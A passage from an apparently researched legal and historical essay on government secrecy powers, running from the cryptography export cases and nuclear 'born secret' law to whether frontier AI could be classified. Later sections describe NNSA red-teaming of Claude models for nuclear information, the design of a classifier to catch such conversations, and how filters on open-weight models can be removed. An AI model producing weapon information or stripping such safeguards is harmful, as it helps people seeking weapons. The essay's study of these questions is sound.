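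The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision in April 2000. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to communicate, just as musicians use a score that most people can't read. But the court also said that judges must take account of what code can do, and that national security can sometimes outweigh the interest in exchanging it. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rules would reduce it. The court did not decide whether the export rules passed this test, and sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the new version of the rules.

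The two courts agreed that source code is speech. The Ninth Circuit panel analysed the restriction as a prior restraint, which the government can rarely justify, while the Sixth Circuit called for a more lenient test that weighs the harm against the burden on speech.

### Why did export control last longer than secrecy?

The NSA's success depended largely on whom it was trying to silence. IBM and Xerox did business with the government and kept quiet when the NSA asked them to. Academics built their careers on publishing, could appeal to the press, and often had universities willing to defend them. By the late 1970s, the important discoveries were coming from academics, and the ideas could be explained in a single talk.

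A government can control a finished product more easily than an idea. A company needs customers, and supporting one weak version for every market can be cheaper than supporting a weaker one for export and a stronger one at home. The export rules could therefore weaken the encryption people used, even though any mathematician could read how to build something stronger.

The rules were probably not the only reason strong cryptography spread slowly. Inman later said it had spread more slowly than he had feared because hardly anyone outside governments wanted it. Demand grew only when people began to shop and bank online in the 1990s, and the controls lasted just a few years after that.

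The export rules also left a weakness behind. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the short "export-grade" keys of the 1990s. The government had stopped requiring those keys 15 years earlier, but programmers had never removed them, and Americans were exposed too.

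## How does the "born secret" rule for nuclear information work?

The government reads the Atomic Energy Act as making nuclear weapons information secret from the moment it is created, even when a private person produces it. But Congress never clearly said that the Act covers private work, and no appeals court has decided the question. Officials have usually persuaded companies to accept secrecy through permits, contracts and requests. They have sued only one private party that refused, *The Progressive* magazine in 1979, and they dropped the case after a newspaper printed essentially the same information.

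### Physicists kept the first nuclear secrets

The physicist Enrico Fermi later said that physicists had started atomic secrecy, not generals or security officers, and that Leo Szilard was mainly responsible. One paper they withheld in 1940 reported the graphite measurement that German scientists got wrong. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes another, in which the Princeton physicist L. A. Turner explained how a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element, plutonium, that might also work in a bomb. German scientists might have found making plutonium easier than separating out uranium-235, the rare form of uranium needed for a uranium bomb.

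Soon after Turner decided to hold his paper back, scientists at Berkeley published their discovery of neptunium, the element just before plutonium. Their report contained a clue to the idea Turner had withheld, and Britain protested through its embassy.

The silence also helped start a rival programme. The Soviet physicist G. N. Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing articles on fission, and he wrote to Stalin in 1942. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, he cited American secrecy as a reason to start building a uranium bomb without delay. Igor Kurchatov agreed to lead a Soviet project that October.

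Inside the American project, officials told scientists only what their own tasks required. Szilard complained to a Senate committee in 1945 that this practice had kept American scientists from realising in 1940 that they could separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb. He thought that without such restrictions, the United States would probably have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. Nobody can test that claim, but some scientists did break the rules to speed up the work. By Szilard's account, at least two of them told others about a Navy method for enriching uranium, and an Army representative later said that the resulting plant had shortened the war by a week.

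### The Acts of 1946 and 1954

After the war, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill that would have let scientists share basic research freely and restricted only technical know-how. His committee abandoned the distinction within four months. It could not find a workable line between the two, and news had broken of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. The committee retitled the bill's "Dissemination of Information" section "Control of Information" and created the category of Restricted Data.

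The category covered "all data" on nuclear weapons, their fuel and nuclear power, and the 1954 Act barely changed the definition. This included most of nuclear science, which the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) released piece by piece. In August 1948 it lifted secrecy from most research in physics and biology, but work on fission and on elements heavier than thorium stayed secret, including work on uranium, plutonium and reactors.

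The Senate committee did not expect the secrecy to last. It said that much of what the United States knew consisted of "secrets of nature" that other nations would discover, and that the protection was weakening day by day.

Information can leave the category in three ways:

- **Declassification.** The 1946 Act allowed this only if publication would not adversely affect the nation's defence and security. The 1954 Act allows it if publication carries no "undue risk", which is an easier test to meet.
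- **Transfer to "Formerly Restricted Data".** Despite its name, this information is still classified. It mostly concerns how the armed forces use nuclear weapons, and the Energy and Defense Departments must agree to the transfer.
- **Transfer to ordinary classification.** Officials can do this with intelligence about other countries' nuclear programmes.

The government has also made an exception to secrecy from birth. Under Energy Department procedures, researchers may work openly on new ways to separate uranium, other than gaseous diffusion and the gas centrifuge, until a method shows a reasonable potential to produce useful amounts of bomb material. The method then becomes secret.

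A 1998 regulation moved practice further from the theory. Before the department classifies privately generated information, the Secretary of Energy or the deputy must personally decide in writing that it is Restricted Data. If the Act makes the information secret automatically, this decision only confirms its status, but it also gives the owner clear notice, which the Act does not require.

### What does the Act forbid?

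Private individuals are allowed to think up Restricted Data, but not to share it with anyone who lacks authorisation. An inventor without a security clearance could lose the right to keep a record of the idea. The main penalties depend on who discloses the information and what that person knows or intends. The table gives the maximum penalties at the time of the *Progressive* case.

| Who discloses the data | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum penalty |
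|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Life in prison and a $20,000 fine |
| Anyone | Reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine |
| Present or former government employees and contractors | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that the information is Restricted Data and the recipient has no right to it | A $2,500 fine |

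If the government believes that someone is about to break these rules, the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction, an order forbidding the act.

The Act also bars patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons. Anyone who makes such an invention must report it to the government or file a patent application within 90 days. People who lose patent rights this way can apply to a compensation board, which can also consider awards for other inventors. These payments are for inventions, and the Act has no general scheme to pay people for staying silent.

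### How did the rule bind private companies?

Congress hardly considered private nuclear research in 1946 because there was almost none. The AEC raised the matter with the Justice Department the next year. Attorney General Tom Clark replied that there was "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to include private work, but he suggested amending the law to remove any doubt. The AEC passed his letter to Congress, which took no action.

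The gap began to matter in 1960, when several American companies proposed to develop the gas centrifuge. The centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to separate uranium-235 from the heavier, more common form. The AEC feared that a country could hide a small centrifuge plant and make bomb material cheaply. But it could not easily reject the companies' proposals, because private firms in Western Europe had done much of the recent research and the US government wanted American firms to compete with them.

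In April 1961 the AEC extended its permit rules to all centrifuge work, including work by companies that wanted no government information. A company with a permit could continue its research and see some of the AEC's own results. In return it had to hand over all its technical data and let the government use its inventions for a royalty. Quist reports that later in the decade the AEC asked four permit holders to stop their research, and all four did.

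There seems to be no record that the government compensated them. Franklin Parks, an AEC lawyer, had concluded in 1965 that the government would owe people nothing if its secrecy rules limited how they used their property. His colleagues had been more nervous in 1964, when they rejected a complete ban on sharing private centrifuge data because it would have raised too sharply the question of whether the government was taking property without paying for it.

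The AEC also spent five years trying to write a general rule that would have required owners of what it called Private Restricted Data to get a permit before sharing it. Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, doubted that Congress had given the AEC such a drastic power without saying so. His department eventually accepted the rule on the condition that the AEC remove references to criminal penalties. When the AEC published drafts in 1967, the New York City Bar Association called the legal basis "fragile support" for such a limit on private people's rights, and the American Civil Liberties Union objected that the rule was a prior restraint. The commissioners reviewed another draft in January 1969, remained unconvinced and never issued the rule.

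Later that year a Michigan company, KMS Industries, told the AEC that it was studying how to heat small pellets of fusion fuel with lasers. The company wanted to control fusion reactions, but its research could also help someone design a hydrogen bomb. With no general rule to apply, the AEC went back to signing "no-cost" contracts with companies. The government paid nothing under these contracts, which let companies continue their research but gave the government a legal basis for controlling who saw the results. The AEC's general counsel had earlier called it "very unorthodox" to require private people to sign such contracts, since governments normally issue orders rather than negotiate them.

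The best-known recent case involves SILEX, a process that uses laser light to pick out uranium-235. Two Australian scientists developed it. Laser Focus World's *Laser Isotope Separation* reports that the United States Enrichment Corporation supported their work from 1996 to 2002 and that their company, Silex Systems, later licensed the process to General Electric.

On 26 June 2001 the Energy Department announced that certain information about SILEX was Restricted Data. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) described this as the first time in over 20 years that the government had used the Atomic Energy Act to classify information from outside government. The newsletter later called the case unique, then corrected itself after the head of the department's classification office recalled at least one other case, which involved a different laser method.

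Classification did not stop Silex from doing business. *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology*, an account from the company's side, says the United States and Australia signed an agreement in 2000 to help bring the process to market, and that both governments then classified it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later licensed a plant in North Carolina to use SILEX, although FAS and other arms control advocates argued that the technology could help spread nuclear weapons. In 2016 the venture developing the process agreed to buy more than 200,000 tonnes of leftover uranium from the Energy Department for a possible plant in Kentucky.

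The money in this case came from commercial partners, and there seems to be no public record of compensation for the secrecy itself. Silex may not have wanted any, because a company that sells a secret process has little reason to publish it, and classification also keeps the details from its competitors.

### Did the government classify a student's bomb design?

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources. He wanted to show that an average physics student could do this, and that the government therefore needed to guard plutonium more carefully. Writers often add that the government then classified his work. Zhang and Henderson, for example, write in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the government classified the design and made it illegal to distribute.

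This is doubtful. Quist's list of disputes over privately generated Restricted Data runs from 1950 to 1979 and does not include Phillips. In 1980, Representative Paul McCloskey listed scientists and private citizens whose writings the Energy Department had classified in recent years, and he didn't mention Phillips either. Neither omission is proof, but both men had good reason to include such a famous example.

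McCloskey did name another student, Dmitri Rotow of Harvard. In 1978 Rotow found a document on a weapon design in the public library at Los Alamos and wrote a paper about it, and the department classified the paper. People may have confused the two stories. Phillips's design could still have been Restricted Data without anyone having classified it, because the legal definition does not depend on an official's decision.

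### *United States v. The Progressive*

In early 1979, Howard Morland, a freelance writer on energy and nuclear weapons, finished an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, titled "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". Morland (2005) later explained that he wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. He had read what government scientists had published and questioned several of them. The government did not argue that he had stolen documents or seen classified ones, though some Energy Department officials suspected that an insider had leaked information to him.

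The magazine itself alerted the government when its managing editor, Samuel Day, sent the Energy Department a copy of the article to check for technical accuracy. The department received it on 27 February. Officials said that parts of the article were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The editors refused on 7 March. The government sued the next day, and on 9 March Robert Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee, temporarily barred publication.

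The government argued that *The Progressive* was about to violate the Act's ban on disclosing information with "reason to believe" that doing so would cause harm. It accepted that some of the article's facts were already public, but claimed that combining public facts could make them secret if the combination threatened immediate and irreparable harm. It said that even Morland's original ideas were secret, because the Act classified them at birth.

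The magazine replied that any diligent reader could find the same information. It cited *United States v. Heine* (1945), the case of a man who had used newspapers, catalogues and conversations with factory employees to compile reports for Germany on the American aircraft industry. An appeals court had held that passing on such lawfully available information was not espionage. The magazine also argued that the Act was too vague, because ordinary people could not tell which nuclear facts the government had declassified.

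The physicist Hans Bethe, one of the government's main witnesses, swore that the article described the essential design of a hydrogen bomb and that nobody had published it before. In 1950 the AEC had asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from Bethe's own article on the hydrogen bomb, and the magazine had destroyed 3,000 printed copies.

Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, ruled for the government on 26 March. He found that the article contained vital concepts that were not public, and that Morland had needed skill to pick out the relevant facts and ask the right questions. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb requires large industry and many capable scientists, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. He cited French physicists in the late 1930s who had overlooked a simple point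 about chain reactions, a mistake nobody noticed for about a year.

Warren distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers because those documents were historical, the government had not shown convincingly how they would harm national security, and no statute had authorised an injunction. He also saw no reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but a later court could correct that error, whereas wrongly allowing publication might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

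This last argument would justify a ban whenever the government described a large enough catastrophe, however unlikely, and Warren did not estimate how likely this one was. His conclusion that the harm would be "immediate" is also hard to reconcile with his own account. Before the article could lead to an explosion, a foreign government would have had to decide to build a hydrogen bomb, spend years developing the necessary industry and then use the weapon.

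Warren was uneasy and offered to appoint two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer to mediate. The parties did not agree, so he issued a preliminary injunction, which would last until a full trial.

### How the secret came out

The injunction stopped the editors from discussing the article as well as printing it. In a recording from Minnesota's public radio network, MPR (1979), the editor, Erwin Knoll, complained that he could not confirm or deny what other people had published. This made it hard for him to explain the case to the public.

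Meanwhile, other people kept finding and discussing the same kind of information. Rotow went back to the Los Alamos library and copied another weapons document, which officials had declassified by mistake. Four scientists at the government's Argonne laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn about what they saw as misuse of the secrecy rules, and the Energy Department classified their letter.

Chuck Hansen, a private citizen interested in nuclear weapons, then wrote an 18-page letter to three members of Congress and several newspapers. He argued that anyone could deduce Morland's ideas from published work, and that the department had let leading government scientists publish the same concepts. The department classified this letter too, and the Justice Department tried to stop the *Daily Californian* newspaper from printing it. On 16 September 1979 the *Madison Press Connection*, a Wisconsin newspaper,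 printed the whole letter.

The government dropped its case. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. Under a settlement in September 1980, Warren released about 95 percent of the secret court papers and the government agreed not to prosecute anyone. The defendants still had to pay about $250,000 in legal costs.

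### Why is the rule's constitutionality still unsettled?

Warren's decision settled little. It was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, which other courts do not have to follow, and the case ended before an appeals court could review it. He also avoided the central question of whether the government can ban information simply because it falls within the definition of Restricted Data. He found that this particular information was dangerous enough to justify an injunction and that the Act was not too vague "as applied to this case", and he said that he could have issued the injunction without the Act.

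A court might never reach the constitutional question, because it would first have to decide whether the Act covers private work. The words "all data" suggest that it does, as does Secretary of War Robert Patterson's 1946 testimony, which warned the Senate committee that existing law did not stop people from sharing military information that private persons had discovered.

However, Congress said almost nothing about private research when it passed either Act. In 1954 a law school dean asked in writing whether the definition covered data that a company had not yet reported to the AEC, and nobody answered him. Mary Cheh, a law professor whose article the House committee reprinted, argued from this history that Congress was probably thinking only of government data. She added that even if the Act covered private data, it prohibited only disclosures made with intent to cause harm or with reason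 to believe they would cause it. On her reading, the government could not require a private company to get security clearances for its own researchers.

Officials have had little reason to seek a clear answer, because a vague law can deter people for as long as no court limits it. In March 1980 the Justice Department and the FBI told Congress that they had little hope of convicting private citizens, because a jury would need proof beyond reasonable doubt of harmful intent or reason to expect harm. McCloskey then asked an Energy Department lawyer whether the threat of using the law was a stronger weapon than the law itself, and the lawyer replied that this "may very well be true".

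The companies most likely to produce Restricted Data also have reasons not to sue. They need government licences to build plants and handle uranium, and some benefit from the secrecy. McCloskey introduced a bill to exempt lawfully published information and to require proof that a private person specifically intended harm, but the definition of Restricted Data still does not exempt lawfully published information.

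### Did secrecy or scarce material do more to slow the spread of nuclear weapons?

Leslie Groves, the general who ran the wartime bomb project, told the Senate in November 1945 that obtaining the uranium or plutonium had been harder than building the bomb afterwards. Mark and Scher likewise note that scientists had published the basic science before the war, while weapons required an industry that only a government could supply. Phillips's case fits this view, since he had a design for a bomb but no plutonium.

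The aftermath of the *Progressive* case also suggests that secrecy was not the main barrier to building a hydrogen bomb. Warren noted that only five countries had hydrogen bombs 26 years after the first test, and took this as a sign that the information was hard to find. But the number would also be small if few countries had the necessary industry. Since Morland and Hansen published, only India and North Korea have newly claimed to have tested a hydrogen bomb. If secrecy had been the main barrier, more countries would probably have done so.

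Secrecy did sometimes slow a nuclear programme, however. The withheld graphite measurement may have helped to keep German scientists on a much harder path. American officials also came to regret how much they released after 1954 to promote nuclear power and influence other countries' programmes. According to Quist, some of this information helped would-be weapon states more than officials had expected. India's nuclear test in 1974 added to these worries, and in 1981 Congress gave the Energy Department limited power to control nuclear information it had already declassified.

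These two explanations overlap, because how to make bomb material is itself a secret worth protecting. That is why the AEC worried about centrifuges. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which used them to enrich uranium for its bombs. Those designs, unlike an article about how a bomb works, helped solve the problem Groves had considered hardest.

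The scarcity of material therefore probably held countries back more than secrecy about weapon design did, and secrecy probably helped most when it covered the production of that material. It is hard to be more precise, since many countries that could have built a bomb chose not to, often because they had signed treaties or relied on an ally's nuclear weapons. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the AEC, said in 1965 that science "cannot for long be kept under lock and key". He argued that other countries had their own scientists and uranium, so the United States should share peaceful technology and rely on inspections to stop them from using it for weapons.

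## Which existing US laws could make frontier AI secret?

No existing US law lets the government make frontier AI secret as a whole. Secrecy laws can cover parts of it, such as a training method in a patent application, a model built for the Pentagon, or an answer that contains nuclear weapons information. But none of them clearly applies to a company that pays for its own training, keeps its methods as trade secrets, and builds a model with no special knowledge of nuclear weapons. To restrict that company, the government would have to rely on export controls, untested readings of emergency laws, or persuasion.

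### Patent secrecy

The Invention Secrecy Act applies only to patent applications, and AI companies file some. Google holds a US patent on the transformer, the network design behind most large language models. But its researchers also published the design in 2017, and a secrecy order after that could not have kept it secret.

The most valuable frontier research probably seldom reaches the Patent Office, though there seems to be no public count of how much does. Mark and Scher's list of what an AI developer might own includes trade secrets in weights but only "potential patents in architecture". Patents suit weights poorly because a patent protects a way of doing something, and weights are a particular set of numbers. A company could patent a new training method, but it would have to explain the method to its rivals. It would then struggle to prove that a rival was using it inside a private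 data centre.

An order would also leave other companies free to publish the same method if they found it themselves and had not applied for a patent. If the Patent Office began issuing many orders on AI methods, companies could avoid them by filing fewer patent applications.

### Work for the government

Ordinary classification covers AI that the government owns, pays for or builds from its own secrets. If a weapons laboratory trains a commercial model further on classified bomb designs, the new weights might reveal those designs, so officials can classify them. Ordinary classification still wouldn't cover the original commercial model.

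This kind of work is growing. In late 2025, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear weapons, asked AI developers, cloud companies and universities about building AI in classified environments, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). NNSA (2026) announced in June that it and Amazon had set up a cloud system for secret nuclear data. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* warns that such projects move sensitive data across more organisations, some with weaker security than others.

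Testing a private model in a classified facility does not make the model classified. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examine their models in classified environments (Nextgov, *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, 2026). Officials can classify what they find. But Executive Order 13526 defines "control" of information as the power of the agency that originated it to regulate access, and an agency that borrows a company's model did not originate it.

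### Could a model be "born secret"?

The Atomic Energy Act is the one secrecy law that might apply to a private model without a contract or a patent application. Zhang and Henderson argue that it may already do so. Their first point is that if a model tells a user how to build a nuclear bomb, the answer may be Restricted Data, even if the model pieced it together from public sources. The government made the same claim about Morland's article in the *Progressive* case.

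They then extend the argument to weights. If a developer releases a model whose weights contain nuclear secrets that the public can retrieve, the weights might be secret from the moment training put the secrets in them. A company that runs a closed model can filter its answers, so perhaps only the outputs would be secret. Filters offer little protection on an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can remove them.

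Zhang and Henderson suggest that the Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine a model's outputs. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction before a release. An injunction matters most for open weights, because nobody can recall a file once thousands of people have copied it.

#### The intent requirement

The Act's main penalties require harmful intent or reason to expect harm. An AI company does not read each answer before its model sends it, and most try to stop dangerous answers.

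Zhang and Henderson reply that Judge Warren applied a standard that was easy to meet in the *Progressive* case. Once he decided that the article was dangerous, he largely assumed that the magazine had reason to believe it would cause harm. They add that AI companies have supplied evidence against themselves. Anthropic, for example, wrote in October 2024 that models were "substantially closer" to posing real risks in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

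This is a weak basis for their prediction of a "high chance" of liability. Warren's ruling binds no other court, and a general warning about future models does not show that a company expected a particular answer to help a particular enemy. The Justice Department doubted in 1980 that it could convict private citizens under the Act, although an injunction requires less proof than a conviction.

The government's case would be much stronger if a company released a model after government experts had told the company that the model produced a workable weapon design. This gives companies a reason to avoid government testing, since they may learn something that makes a later release illegal, and a company that never checks can claim it didn't know.

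#### Which weights hold the secret?

Training spreads what a model learns across many weights, and the same weights usually help with other tasks, so nobody can reliably separate the weights that encode a bomb design and declare the rest unclassified. Zhang and Henderson suggest that perhaps only the weights "attributable to the nuclear information" would be born secret, but a court would probably have to treat either the whole model or none of it as Restricted Data.

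It would also matter how the model produced the answer. A model that had memorised a leaked weapons document and could repeat it would resemble a copy of the document, and the argument for secrecy would be strong. A model that had learned enough physics to work out a design would be more like a physicist. The Act limits what physicists may say about bombs, but it is not usually read as making their education Restricted Data. If the ability to work out a design were enough to make a model Restricted Data, every model good enough at physics would be secret, including models trained without any classified information.

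Developers would also struggle to know when they had crossed the legal line, because checking whether a bomb design is correct requires knowledge of real ones. *FMF Research Update: Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, describes meetings in which nuclear experts said the risk was hard to assess without extensive expertise and highly classified information. The Forum proposes avoiding this problem by focusing on the security of nuclear sites and nuclear material, which is the scarcest thing a bomb-maker needs.

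Even read broadly, the Atomic Energy Act would not cover most dangerous AI. A model that finds flaws in banking software or helps someone grow a virus contains no Restricted Data, and neither do the methods used to train it.

Zhang and Henderson also point out that the Act may, as a side effect, override state rules on what AI models can reveal about nuclear weapons, because it contains no clause preserving state law. This could have affected a 2024 California bill, later vetoed, that would have held developers liable for mass-casualty weapons built with their models' help. They end their article by questioning their own remedy, writing that if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps worry less about the information and more about what people do with it.

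### What does the NNSA do with AI companies?

In practice, the Energy Department has handled nuclear risk from AI through cooperation. Its page *AI*, on its national security work, describes the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) as leading the US government's tests of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk.

Its best-documented partner is Anthropic. In April 2024, NNSA staff began trying to make the company's Claude 3 Sonnet reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The staff later tested the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

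The partners then built a filter, which Anthropic announced on 21 August 2025, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported. It is a *classifier*, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones, much as an email service picks out spam. Anthropic describes how they made it without exchanging their secrets:

1. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that separate work on weapons from ordinary questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see.
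2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. To avoid handing over users' conversations, the company generated artificial prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier.
4. The NNSA checked the results, and Anthropic used its comments to improve the classifier.

In testing, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 96.2 percent.

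The perfect score on harmless prompts is weak evidence that the classifier would raise few false alarms in real use. Those three figures are consistent only if nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300, so perhaps 80 or 90 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags one in every hundred harmless conversations would have a good chance of flagging none of them. In real use, where almost every conversation is harmless, the same error rate would produce far more false alarms than correct flags.

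The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic began running it on a share of Claude's conversations. It flagged some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East, but a second step that reviewed several flagged conversations together cleared them. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

The arrangement protects nuclear information while letting the company keep selling the model. But it works only if the company controls access, so it cannot work for an open-weight model after release.

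Anthropic has also introduced Claude at Lawrence Livermore, one of the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons. But Congress allows the NNSA to spend its AI research money only on its nuclear security missions, under U.S. Code's *Appropriate scoping of artificial intelligence research within the administration*. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*, a summary of the law that set this limit, notes that other parts of the Energy Department may still run national security AI programmes.

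Two members of Congress now want to write the testing into law. U.S. Congress' *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), a House bill of 27 July, would create a programme under the NNSA to test advanced AI for nuclear risks. It would apply only to developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years, according to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026). These developers would have to give testers secure access and technical information, and the programme would run for seven years. The announcement describes tests, safeguards and reports to Congress, but does not mention any power to classify a model.

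### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the military could get what it needed from industry. Under the act, the president can allocate materials, services and facilities, forbid hoarding of scarce materials, demand information, and order companies to put government contracts ahead of others.

Each of the Act's main powers is a way to obtain something, and its broad purpose does not add a power to forbid publication. The Act's definition of "national defense", quoted by the Mercatus Center, a research institute, includes homeland security, energy production, space and emergency preparedness. A president could easily argue that a model able to attack power stations falls within it.

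Mark and Scher consider how those powers would apply to AI. They think that, on a generous reading, the president could make cloud companies prioritize customers the government has vetted, or refuse unvetted ones. Advanced chips might count as a scarce material, but model weights would not, because anyone who has them can copy them. The government could use its power to collect information to make companies report large training runs, but that would not stop them from releasing the models. Mark and Scher conclude that the Act would probably not support a ban on open weights or the classification of AI research.

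Presidents have used the Act on AI companies, or threatened to, for other purposes. In 2023 President Joe Biden used it to make developers of the largest models report on their training, cybersecurity and safety tests, as Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) explained. Critics said he had stretched the law, but nobody challenged the order before the next administration revoked it, so no court ruled on even this modest use.

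The Pentagon threatened a more forceful step in February 2026. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the company refused to drop those terms. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he might invoke the Act to use the software anyway, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

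Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the legal answer depended on exactly what the government demanded, and that the statute's ambiguities "cut both ways". Lawfare reported that by the end of that week the administration had apparently dropped the threat and moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Hegseth wanted more access to a model, which is much closer to the Act's purpose than an order to hide one. If lawyers could not agree on that case, a secrecy order under the same Act would be very risky.

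### Emergency economic powers and export controls

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat can block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. A president might be able to use it to stop an American company from selling model access to a Chinese customer, but it gives no obvious power over a company that shares a method only with other Americans.

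Congress has also barred presidents from using the Act to restrict exports of "information or informational materials", unless certain other laws already control them. In 2020 federal judges relied on that exemption to block an attempt to ban TikTok. A research paper on training methods would clearly count as informational material, but it is less clear whether model weights would.

Lawyers differ over how useful the Act is. A 2026 Lawfare commentary on whether the president could make companies submit models for vetting suggested that the Act could be dismissed "fairly easily". It also dismissed the Communications Act of 1934, which includes wartime powers over communications networks, and treated the Defense Production Act as the more serious candidate.

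Export controls can restrict more of frontier AI than any of these laws. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that these controls already cover model answers that contain controlled technical data. In tests by the Law Reform Institute, models from four leading US developers each produced information that probably counted as such data. The government can also use the threat of controls to pressure developers, which is why HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) calls the review of new models that began in June 2026 "not-so 'voluntary'."

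### Can an agency claim the power anyway?

Mark and Scher conclude that no agency now has the authority to classify AI research and that Congress would have to grant it. An agency might still try to claim this authority under an old statute, but two recent Supreme Court decisions make that harder.

*West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022) concerned a plan to cut carbon emissions from power stations. The Clean Air Act let the agency set standards based on the "best system of emission reduction", which the agency read to include shifting electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar power. The Court held that this phrase was too vague to authorize such an important decision. Under the *major questions doctrine*, an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance must show "clear congressional authorization".

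Mark and Scher have no doubt that the doctrine would apply to a licensing system for AI models, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. They also apply it to the classification of research. The statute would have to make clear that controlling AI models or research was part of the agency's job, though Congress would not have to name every measure.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what an ambiguous law means. This ended a 40-year practice, under a precedent called *Chevron*, of accepting an agency's interpretation if it was reasonable. Judges can still find an agency's view persuasive, especially if its reasoning is thorough and it has held the same view for a long time.

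If the Energy Department announced that open weights were Restricted Data, a judge would now decide independently whether Congress meant the words "all data" to cover a general-purpose model. Under *Chevron*, the department could have argued that the words were ambiguous and its reading was reasonable. It also could not point to a long-held view, because the question is new. It would do better with a narrow claim about a model that reproduced a particular weapon design, which would stay close to the subject Congress had in mind.

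#### Lawyers who see more room

In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock (2024) is more hopeful about the laws already in force. Bullock calls several "particularly promising", including the Defense Production Act, export controls, the emergency powers law and conditions on federal funding, but ranks the Atomic Energy Act lower.

Much of this disagreement comes from asking different questions. Bullock's memo, published by the Institute for Law & AI, is about oversight, which includes reporting and testing, while Mark and Scher ask who could ban a release or classify research. A law that lets officials demand a safety report may help with oversight but be useless for banning a release or classifying research. Both sides agree on the main point, since the memo says that a robust system "would almost certainly require new legislation".

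The administration's actions in 2026 did not settle which laws could make frontier AI secret. In July the law firm Paul Weiss described a "fabric" of executive orders and export control directives with no overarching federal regulations. On 3 August five senators asked the administration which legal authorities it meant to use when restricting access to advanced models, according to another firm, Spencer Fane.

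Some in Congress have begun to look at the nuclear precedent. Harrigan (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed that the Pentagon plan how to limit the spread of highly advanced AI, "potentially drawing from" the Energy Department's handling of Restricted Data. The plan would cover model weights and the "core insights" needed to build such systems. The amendment also directed the Pentagon to identify gaps in its authority, but gave no one the power to classify a private company's research.

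New legislation might not produce a fast system. Mark and Scher explain that under the usual procedure, a major new rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, another 30 to 60 days open to public comment, and up to 90 days in a second review. Together these steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. Rules about military or foreign affairs can skip the comment period, and Mark and Scher urge Congress to exempt an AI agency from most of the other steps.

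### What each law reaches

| Law | Weights | Training methods | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention Secrecy Act | Hardly ever, because companies have little reason to put them in a patent application | Only methods in a patent application | Only an invention that someone tries to patent |
| Executive Order 13526 (ordinary classification) | Models the government owns or has built, including those trained on its secrets | Methods developed under a government contract | Answers that contain classified information, and the government's own test results |
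| Atomic Energy Act | Disputed; the best case is an open-weight model that reproduces a weapon design | No | Nuclear weapons information, but the main penalties require intent or reason to expect harm |
| Defense Production Act | Might force a company to supply a model; no clear power to stop a release | Can make a company report to the government | No clear power |
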